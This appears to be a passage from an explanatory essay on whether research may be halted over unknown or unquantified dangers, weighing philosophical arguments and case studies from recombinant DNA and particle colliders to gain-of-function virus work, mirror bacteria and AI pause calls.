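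Clarke suspects that people miss this contradiction because they judge a risk by how easily they can think of examples. Someone worrying about an escaped organism is probably not thinking about the missing vaccine.

John Weckert and Jim Moor try to break the tie by arguing that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to do good. On this view, a scientist who starts a plague does something worse than a government whose research ban leaves a disease uncured. Clarke replies that the stronger duty does not always win. If a well-meaning bystander were about to set off a bomb by mistake, it could be right to knock him out with a rock to save many other people. Both options may also involve the same kind of duty, in which case ranking the duties doesn't help.

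Another philosopher, Per Sandin, thinks common sense supports precaution. He imagines a hiker who won't drink from a stream because there might be a dead reindeer further up. Clarke answers that the hiker may be unconsciously weighing his thirst against the danger, and would drink if he were badly dehydrated.

Like Manson's objection, Clarke's dilemma has less force against someone who has reason to think one option is more dangerous than the other. Comparing costs and benefits can also favour stopping an experiment. In the earlier example, research with a 1 in 500 chance of causing the loss would not be worth doing.

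The dilemma also depends on how much research the halt covers. Stirling (2016) complains that even academic writers on precaution often pay "scant attention" to the form precaution takes in a particular setting. Ending all genetic engineering could easily deprive the world of a vaccine, but postponing one experiment for a year probably wouldn't.

### Pamuk's case for acting on fear

*Risk and Fear* (Pamuk 2021) says that people who want to stop research usually make a slippery-slope argument that the research will lead to use of the technology, that nobody should use it, and that nobody should therefore do the research. Pamuk accepts that scientific uncertainty makes this argument hard to prove or disprove, and asks instead whether a society *may* restrict research before anyone has established the risk. She answers that it may, building on the rules for medical trials, and also defends this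 answer in her book.

1. A trial needs approval from a board of experts and consent from each subject.
2. A patient may refuse for any reason, including a fear that the experts consider groundless.
3. Nobody can opt out of a change to the whole planet's climate. Giving every person a veto would put too heavy a restriction on research, so people have to decide together.
4. A democratic society may therefore refuse research that frightens it, even if experts have not found enough evidence of harm.

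She adds that when the evidence is thin, experts' judgements are more likely to reflect their own assumptions and values. She wants people to check their fears against the evidence first, and does not think that fear should always prevail. She also limits the argument to technologies that could cause a catastrophe in some scientifically plausible way, so a danger that nobody can describe would not qualify by itself. But if a technology does meet that condition, then under her argument people can also take into account their fear of its unforeseen effects.

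The comparison with a patient is imperfect because a patient who refuses treatment decides only for herself, whereas a majority that stops research also decides for the people it might have saved. Pamuk accepts that the decision is collective and compares it to setting a limit on pollution. But regulators usually base such limits on expected harm, while Pamuk would let fear count even when experts have found too little evidence of harm.

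Another worry is that influential people could manipulate public fear. Pamuk acknowledges this and describes robotics and AI researchers' campaign to ban autonomous weapons as "elite-led alarmism". She proposes a "science court" where ordinary citizens would question experts on both sides. This might help, but she also allows fear to guide decisions when the evidence is highly disputed, and a determined campaigner can create a dispute. Crease worried about campaigns of this kind against vaccines.

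It may also seem unfair to restrict scientists because of what other people might do with their results. Pamuk replies that people share responsibility for harm they helped cause and could reasonably have foreseen, as in the law of negligence. This is a good answer when a scientist designs a weapon, but it doesn't work when the danger is unlisted, because nobody could have foreseen it.

### What people can undo

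Pamuk thinks the most serious objection is that it is generally better to learn more first and decide later. She replies that waiting can make the later decision worse. A society may spend so much on developing a technology that it feels committed to using it, and companies that expect to profit may pressure its regulators. Sollie and Düwell describe a similar problem, which David Collingridge called the control dilemma. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, controlling it is slow and expensive.

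Nobody can withdraw knowledge once it has spread. Sandberg's example is research that produced a more dangerous form of mousepox, whose results "will be with us till the end of time". A government can lift a halt on research, which seems to favour stopping first and reconsidering later. But a temporary halt can become permanent if only the forbidden experiments could provide the evidence that would justify lifting it. Specialists may also leave the field. Pamuk admits that her claims about waiting are hypotheses that need testing, and the same is true of these worries about halts.

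A halt in one country may also move the work to another. When Pamuk wrote, fewer than 100 researchers worldwide were thought to be studying stratospheric cooling, and only one American team was close to large field experiments. An American restriction could therefore have stopped such experiments for some time. Autonomous weapons are different, because a country has more reason to develop them if its rivals have stopped. Pamuk thinks only an international agreement could restrict that research effectively.

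Moving research elsewhere can make it more dangerous. If a ban ended half of a research programme and drove the other half to laboratories with three times the accident rate, the expected number of accidents would rise by 50%. Even without a ban, one careless group may cause a disaster. Suppose ten groups could each run a dangerous experiment, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe and going ahead. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40%. Sandberg concludes that each group should be more cautious than its own judgement suggests.

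### Measures short of a ban

People can ban an experiment without knowing how it would do harm. But to justify a permanent ban, they need grounds for thinking that the danger outweighs everything the research might achieve, and that later discoveries won't change this. Restrictions other than a permanent ban require different knowledge.

**Staged experiments** start small so that researchers can check for harm before going further. They don't have to know what the harm would be, but they need reason to think that it would grow with the size of the experiment and become detectable in time for them to stop. A small release of sulphate might reveal unexpected damage to the ozone layer, but starting a collider with fewer collisions would give no warning if a single strangelet could consume the Earth.

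Containment requires knowing how a danger could escape. A well-sealed laboratory can hold germs that nobody has identified, as long as they spread in familiar ways. No physical barrier would stop vacuum decay, and sealing a laboratory doesn't prevent harm from a dangerous result that its staff publish. Restricting publication might help with published results, but only if somebody recognises the danger before the paper appears.

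**Independent review** doesn't require a probability, but the reviewers must understand the experiment and have nothing to gain from it. Flu researchers Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka responded to Lipsitch and Galvani's report by saying that their own research had full ethical, safety and security approval. Other researchers doubted that the approvals were right. *Geoengineering Tensions* argues that governing climate engineering research requires going beyond science's traditional boundaries, which may conflict with the incentives that make science productive. Outside reviewers can find mistakes in a safety argument and may think of a danger that the researchers missed, but they can't show that no other dangers remain.

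**A time-limited halt** makes sense if people expect to learn something useful before it ends, perhaps from safer research or a better-designed laboratory. In the earlier example, suppose that a year's delay would reduce the value of the research by 5%, or about 0.5. The halt would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of the research causing the loss by more than about 1 in 20,000. Nobody could measure such a small change, but people can ask what the researchers would do differently after a year. If they would do nothing differently, the case for a halt will be just as strong after the year, and a series of short halts could become a permanent ban without anyone having to justify one.

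## What did past halts to research, and refusals to halt, rest on?

Biologists tried a temporary halt in 1974, soon after they had learned to join DNA from different species. Since then, people have tried, sometimes successfully, to stop particle colliders, experiments on dangerous viruses, work towards "mirror-image" bacteria, and the training of powerful AI systems. In each case we can ask what people feared, whether they could say how it would happen, whether they had a probability for it, and who decided.

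### Recombinant DNA

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists worldwide to postpone two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into bacteria or other things that copy themselves.

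The eleven signatories explained how this might do harm. Researchers usually copy a piece of DNA by putting it into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. If altered bacteria escaped, they might spread the new genes widely, and genes from a tumour virus might make cancer more common. The signatories gave no probability and wrote that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", because few experiments had measured the hazards.

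They also worried about effects that nobody could predict, since joining any foreign DNA to a system that copies it makes a molecule with uncertain properties. This worry applied to a much wider group of experiments, those that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. They asked only that scientists weigh plans for these experiments carefully, even though they also had a specific concern that animal DNA often contains stretches found in tumour viruses. They did not treat unpredictability as a sufficient reason to stop.

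Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science. It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and others, met at Asilomar in California. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that the participants agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. These ranged from laboratory coats and no eating at the bench for the safest experiments to air locks, showers on the way out and filtered or incinerated exhaust air for the most dangerous.

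They also planned to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, which they thought could make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude". This precaution protects against some dangers that nobody has named, because a bacterium that dies outside the laboratory can't carry a gene far, whatever the gene does. But it doesn't protect against every danger, since Berg and colleagues acknowledged that the DNA itself might be infectious and that very little was known about this.

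The participants kept some experiments on hold, including those with DNA from highly dangerous germs, with genes for toxins, or with batches of more than 10 litres that might make something harmful. They accepted that risk estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and said later research might show that many of the hazards were smaller or less likely than they suspected.

The US National Institutes of Health issued rules based on the Asilomar scheme in 1976 and began to relax them before the end of the decade. By then researchers had found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut, and that the DNA of a mouse tumour virus was far less infectious inside these bacteria than the virus itself. By the early 1980s, most experiments no longer needed special approval.

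### Colliders in court

The scare about the Brookhaven collider grew out of a reader's letter. Scientific American recounts that the reader asked whether the machine might make black holes that would devour the planet. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed this in his reply but mentioned strangelets, and newspapers took up the story. Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, then ordered a safety review. *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* (Physics Today, 2000) reports that the reviewers examined three named mechanisms: black holes, strangelets and an unstable vacuum. Walter Wagner's lawsuits to stop the collider, filed in California in 1999 and in New York in 2000, both failed.

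Opponents of CERN's collider went to several courts. A Swiss court dismissed their case because CERN has immunity there by treaty. The European Court of Human Rights refused to order a temporary halt, in a short email that gave no reasons. In Germany, a woman argued that the government, as a member of CERN, had to make the laboratory limit its collisions to a "harmless amount" of energy, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Large Hadron Collider unlikely to cause apocalypse, court rules*. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) found her complaint inadmissible because she had not substantiated it. SBS's *Woman fails to halt atom smasher* quotes the judges as saying that she could not give "a coherent account of how her fears would come about", which nobody could give for an unknown unknown.

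Wagner and another man, Luis Sancho, sued in Hawaii under a law that requires the US government to study the environmental effects of its major actions. Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008). Legal Planet's *Can NEPA Save the World* (2009) explains that the project was not a major federal action because the United States had paid less than 10% of the collider's cost and had no say in running it. Gillmor wrote that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in politics.

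In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three Ninth Circuit judges said that a "speculative fear of future harm" does not give anyone the right to sue. They also pointed out that CERN was not a party to the case, so a ruling for Wagner, one of the plaintiffs, would not have stopped its collider.

No court held a full hearing on whether the collider was safe. In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson says he thinks one should have, but he shows that the usual legal tools work badly here. An American judge can order a temporary halt if the plaintiff raises "serious questions" and would suffer much more from a wrong decision than the defendant would. A claim that the collider could destroy the Earth easily meets the second condition. To apply the first, the judge would have to assess physics that few physicists can follow, perhaps ten days after receiving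 the case.

Expert witnesses would not settle the case either. Judges are supposed to ask whether an expert's theory is testable, but a test that confirmed the plaintiffs' theory would cause the catastrophe they want to prevent. Judges may also ask whether most scientists accept the theory. Johnson objects that this is circular, because the plaintiffs claim that particle physicists have misjudged the risk of their own experiment.

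Cost–benefit analysis has a different problem. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, used it to assess the Brookhaven collider, assuming a 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe per year for ten years. He valued each life at $50,000, multiplied by six billion people, and doubled the result to account for future generations. This put the loss at $600 trillion, or about $500 trillion after discounting. Johnson repeated the calculation with slightly different guesses.

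| | Posner | Johnson's variation |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a life | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| Benefit of the research | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Cost of the machine | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Expected loss from catastrophe | $0.5 billion | $0.18 billion |
| Net benefit | −$0.1 billion | $1.1 billion |

Posner chose a low value for a life because people demand less than proportionate compensation for very small risks. Johnson objects that a death is the same loss however unlikely the accident that caused it. If each life is worth $5 million, a figure economists derive from the extra pay for dangerous jobs, the expected loss from the same tiny risk is $30 billion, not counting future generations.

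Johnson did find a precedent for stopping an activity without a reliable probability. In 1946, a railway company in Kentucky asked a federal appeals court to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine, because the mountainside might slide onto the tracks. The judges accepted that a slide was unlikely to hit a train, but sided with the railway, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". The case is a precedent for unquantified risks but not for unknown unknowns, because the judges knew how a slide could hit a train, and the trial court had found some slipping probable.

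For cases that judges can't decide on the science, Johnson suggests examining the scientists and their work:

- Is the theory behind the safety argument new or changing quickly?
- How likely is a mistake in the data or the calculations?
- Could the group's culture have discouraged doubts?
- Do the people giving the assurance stand to gain from the experiment?

CERN did poorly on Johnson's preliminary assessment. John Ellis, one of its physicists, had called the physics of microscopic black holes "a fast moving subject". Everyone who wrote the two main papers on black-hole safety had some connection with CERN. Johnson remarked that a drug company would face an enormous scandal if it relied on a safety panel of its own employees. But he did not conclude that the collider should be stopped, and he thought a disaster very unlikely.

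His questions suit judges because they require no probability estimates and little physics. They help a judge decide how far to trust a safety argument, but not how likely a catastrophe would be if the argument failed, which Ord and colleagues found the hardest number to estimate. Many specialised fields would also do badly on the last question, since the people who understand an experiment are often those who want to do it. Evidence of bias therefore seems a better reason for ordering an independent review than for banning an experiment.

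### Viruses that spread more easily

In the early 2000s a strain of bird flu, H5N1, killed more than 60% of the people it was known to have infected, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Researchers at two laboratories altered it so that it spread more easily between mammals. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that they wanted to find the genetic changes that health officials should watch for in nature. A US advisory board asked for a delay in publication, fearing that someone could use the details to make a weapon.

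In January 2012, the researchers and their colleagues, 39 in all, announced a 60-day pause. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, it covered only work that might make highly dangerous H5N1 viruses spread more easily between mammals, and experiments with live viruses already known to spread between ferrets. The researchers maintained throughout that their work was safe and important. They paused it because of the "intense public debate", to give people time to discuss the rules. They ended the pause a year later, after three of them said that some countries met the conditions for resuming.

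The US government imposed the next halt in October 2014. After accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, it stopped new funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The accidents had not involved viruses altered in this way, but they showed that well-equipped laboratories make mistakes.

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, based their case for safer methods on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on people written after the Second World War. *Gain-of-Function Research* reports that Lipsitch and his co-authors considered experiments with such pathogens unjustified unless an objective, quantitative analysis proved otherwise.

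Later in 2014, Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby published an estimate in the journal *mBio*. They started from the infection rate that Sandberg also used, about 0.2% a year for each laboratory, and assumed that each infection had a 5% to 60% chance of spreading widely. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory about a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. After accounting for how many people a new flu might infect and kill, they calculated an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year.

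Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two bird-flu projects, replied in the same journal in 2015. He argued that the average for other laboratories did not apply to his, because his had special equipment and trained, vaccinated staff, and could isolate anyone who became infected. After adjusting for these precautions, he estimated that a pandemic would occur less than once in 33 billion years.

If both figures are for one laboratory, they differ by a factor of at least three million. The two sides agreed about what might happen but disagreed about which laboratories were similar enough to count and how much each precaution reduced the risk. Fouchier had good reasons to think his laboratory was safer than average. But a figure as low as his is right only if the precautions fail independently, like the safety valves in Hansson's example, and one careless worker might get round several at once. If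 there was even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the lower end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range was right, the risk was at least 1 in 10 million per year, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's figure.

The government commissioned a larger study from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which produced about 1,000 pages in 2016. Gryphon mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones, because there was too little data on human error in laboratories to estimate the absolute risk reliably. It could therefore identify which alterations would make an accident worse, but not whether the total risk was closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's number or to Fouchier's.

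Officials ended the pause without settling that question. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, they lifted it in December 2017 and adopted a system for reviewing proposals to make a potential pandemic virus more transmissible or more deadly. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) wanted the government to publish these reviews in advance and require senior officials to sign off on approvals.

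In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. Just before then, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to replace the policy within 120 days. The order defines this research by its possible results, such as making a germ more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat, but like the earlier pauses it contains no probabilities.

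### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed units and its DNA from right-handed ones. In principle, biologists could build a bacterium with every molecule reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to make such a cell, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build one without compelling evidence that it would be safe.

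They reasoned from what biologists know about ordinary bacteria.

1. Immune systems detect bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, and reversed molecules might not fit the detectors. People, animals and plants might all be vulnerable.
2. Viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check would probably be unable to infect or digest a reversed one.
3. Some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form, so a mirror bacterium could feed on them outside a laboratory.
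4. Such a bacterium might therefore spread across the world and cause fatal infections that nobody could stop.

The group gave no overall probability. Nobody has ever made a mirror bacterium, so there is no record of accidents to base an estimate on, and Crease would presumably call any figure fictive. But scientists can test parts of the argument without making the bacterium. For example, they can build single mirror-image proteins and see how well immune cells respond to them. The 38 scientists did not want to stop work on single mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

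The warning was relatively easy to follow because those who issued it thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. Few people had jobs or investments that depended on one, so there was much less of the pressure that Pamuk expects when a society waits. Biologists and policy experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 to discuss which experiments should be off limits.

### AI

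In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories cited the risks of propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation, but gave no probability. They objected that developers were building systems nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". The leading companies did not pause. In October 2025 the institute organised a shorter statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe.

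Other people who favour restrictions do cite probabilities. In 2024 the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore such figures. Their main argument is the political one that a government limiting people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can't simply reject. Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to justify a probability.

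The first method is to count similar events, as car insurers do. They think extinction caused by AI has no useful reference class, since we can't infer from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people would lose control of a superintelligent machine. The second method is to calculate from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and the institutions that govern it will develop.

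That leaves personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to read off the graph. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

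Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions hardly shows whether she exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that she never goes below 1%. If the events' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. Telling which of them is better would take about 100 million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another.

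Their conclusion that such an exaggeration is "empirically undetectable" goes too far. Someone could detect it by looking only at the events to which the second forecaster gave 1%. In their example, these events happen about 0.5% of the time, so out of 10,000 of them about 50 would occur instead of the expected 100, and chance would almost never produce so large a gap. But this test would not work for a claimed risk of one in a million unless someone could collect millions of such events. And a forecaster's good record with common disasters may be weak evidence of accuracy about extinction.

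*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, written by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities in policy, even for rare or unique events. Other people can hold a forecaster to a number, whereas someone who says only that a disaster "might" happen can never be wrong. This is a good reason to ask for forecasts about AI over the next year or two, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to learn from it.

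Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to *increase* the risk of extinction. One of their readers made a more damaging objection, asking how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They answer similar worries by saying that whoever wants to limit people's freedom has to produce the evidence. That rule assigns the burden of proof, as it did when Crease defended the collider, but it doesn't show that leaving AI unrestricted is safer. The objection doesn't undermine their more modest advice to choose policies that do some good whatever the risk turns out to be. The reader accepted this advice, but wanted the policies to work whether the risk is high or negligible.

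A commenter on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests that people should settle how high the risk would have to be for them to accept a particular sacrifice before they try to estimate it. If everyone would fund a cheap precaution at any risk above 0.1%, they needn't argue about whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%. The same disagreement could still matter a great deal to a decision about stopping all development.

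AI companies have written thresholds of this kind in terms of what a system can do, so they don't need a probability. Reuters reported that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Roughly, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI had therefore specified the danger exactly, but it acted before it was sure that Astra had the capability. It classed Astra as critical on 1 September and began to release it two days later, with safeguards that make the public version refuse advanced cyber requests.

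### Did anyone halt research over a danger nobody had named?

| Case | How the harm would happen | Probability offered | Who decided | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Bacteria spread genes for resistance, toxins or tumours | None | Scientists, then US health officials | A halt, then containment rules that officials relaxed |
| Colliders | Black holes, strangelets or vacuum decay | Upper bounds | The laboratories; courts would not intervene | No halt |
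| Altered viruses | A virus escapes, or someone uses it as a weapon | Estimates millions of times apart | Researchers, then the US government | Two halts, case-by-case review, then a new pause in 2025 |
| Mirror bacteria | Immune systems and natural enemies fail to stop them | None | Scientists in the field | A call not to build them |
| AI | Loss of control; automated cyberattacks | Disputed guesses about extinction; none needed for OpenAI's pause | The companies | No general halt; one company restricted work on a model |

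In every halt, people could describe a harm and at least some of the steps that would lead to it, so none rested only on an unknown unknown. None depended on an agreed probability either. The US government paused virus research even though estimates of the risk differed far more than the tournament's estimates of extinction from AI.

People who call for a halt have a practical reason to name a mechanism, because they have to say what should stop. Berg's committee could list two types of experiment because its members knew which genes they feared. The flu researchers could exempt most flu research, and the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria could exempt mirror proteins. Someone who fears only an unknown danger in a new field cannot separate the dangerous experiments from the rest, and would have to ask for a halt to the whole field or to none of it.

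The 2023 letter about AI comes closest to an appeal to unnamed danger, because its signatories objected partly that nobody could predict what the systems would do. They asked for a halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4, a threshold based on novelty rather than on a particular harm. The companies did not comply. This is weak evidence about whether such appeals work, because the companies also had far more money at stake than the biologists of 1974, and five well-known cases are not a random sample.

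Unnamed dangers did influence the precautions. The Asilomar participants chose bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and made the rules strictest at the beginning because so much was unknown. Once they had a named danger as a reason to be careful, they could choose measures that also protected against unnamed ones.

### What a quiet outcome shows

No epidemic followed when biologists resumed their work on recombinant DNA, and the collider has not destroyed the Earth. The absence of an epidemic could mean that the experiments were harmless, that the containment worked, or that everyone was lucky. It therefore does not prove that the fears were foolish, although people often cite such outcomes as proof.

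A period without a rare event is also weak evidence about how likely the event is. Suppose ten laboratories work on altered flu viruses for ten years. If Lipsitch and Inglesby are right, the chance that they cause no pandemic is between about 90% and 99%. If Fouchier is right, it is almost exactly 100%. Both sides would therefore expect ten years without a pandemic, although their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of millions.

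Ellis told an audience at CERN in 2008 that the best way to end the argument about the collider was to get it working, since everyone would know within weeks that the safety panel had been right. Johnson replied that in the disaster scenarios a black hole could sit inside the Earth for a long time, growing slowly, before anyone noticed it. Starting the machine might end the debate without answering the question. (Soon afterwards a faulty electrical connection released a large amount of helium and tore part of the collider from its concrete floor, which delayed the first collisions by more than a year.)

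Nobody can confirm that a halt was right by waiting either, because if nobody ever builds a mirror bacterium, nobody will find out whether one would have spread. The biologists of the 1970s learned more because they used their halt to test the steps they thought would lead to harm, such as whether their bacteria could survive in the gut and whether the DNA inside them could infect a mouse. They could design those tests only because they had said what harm they feared.
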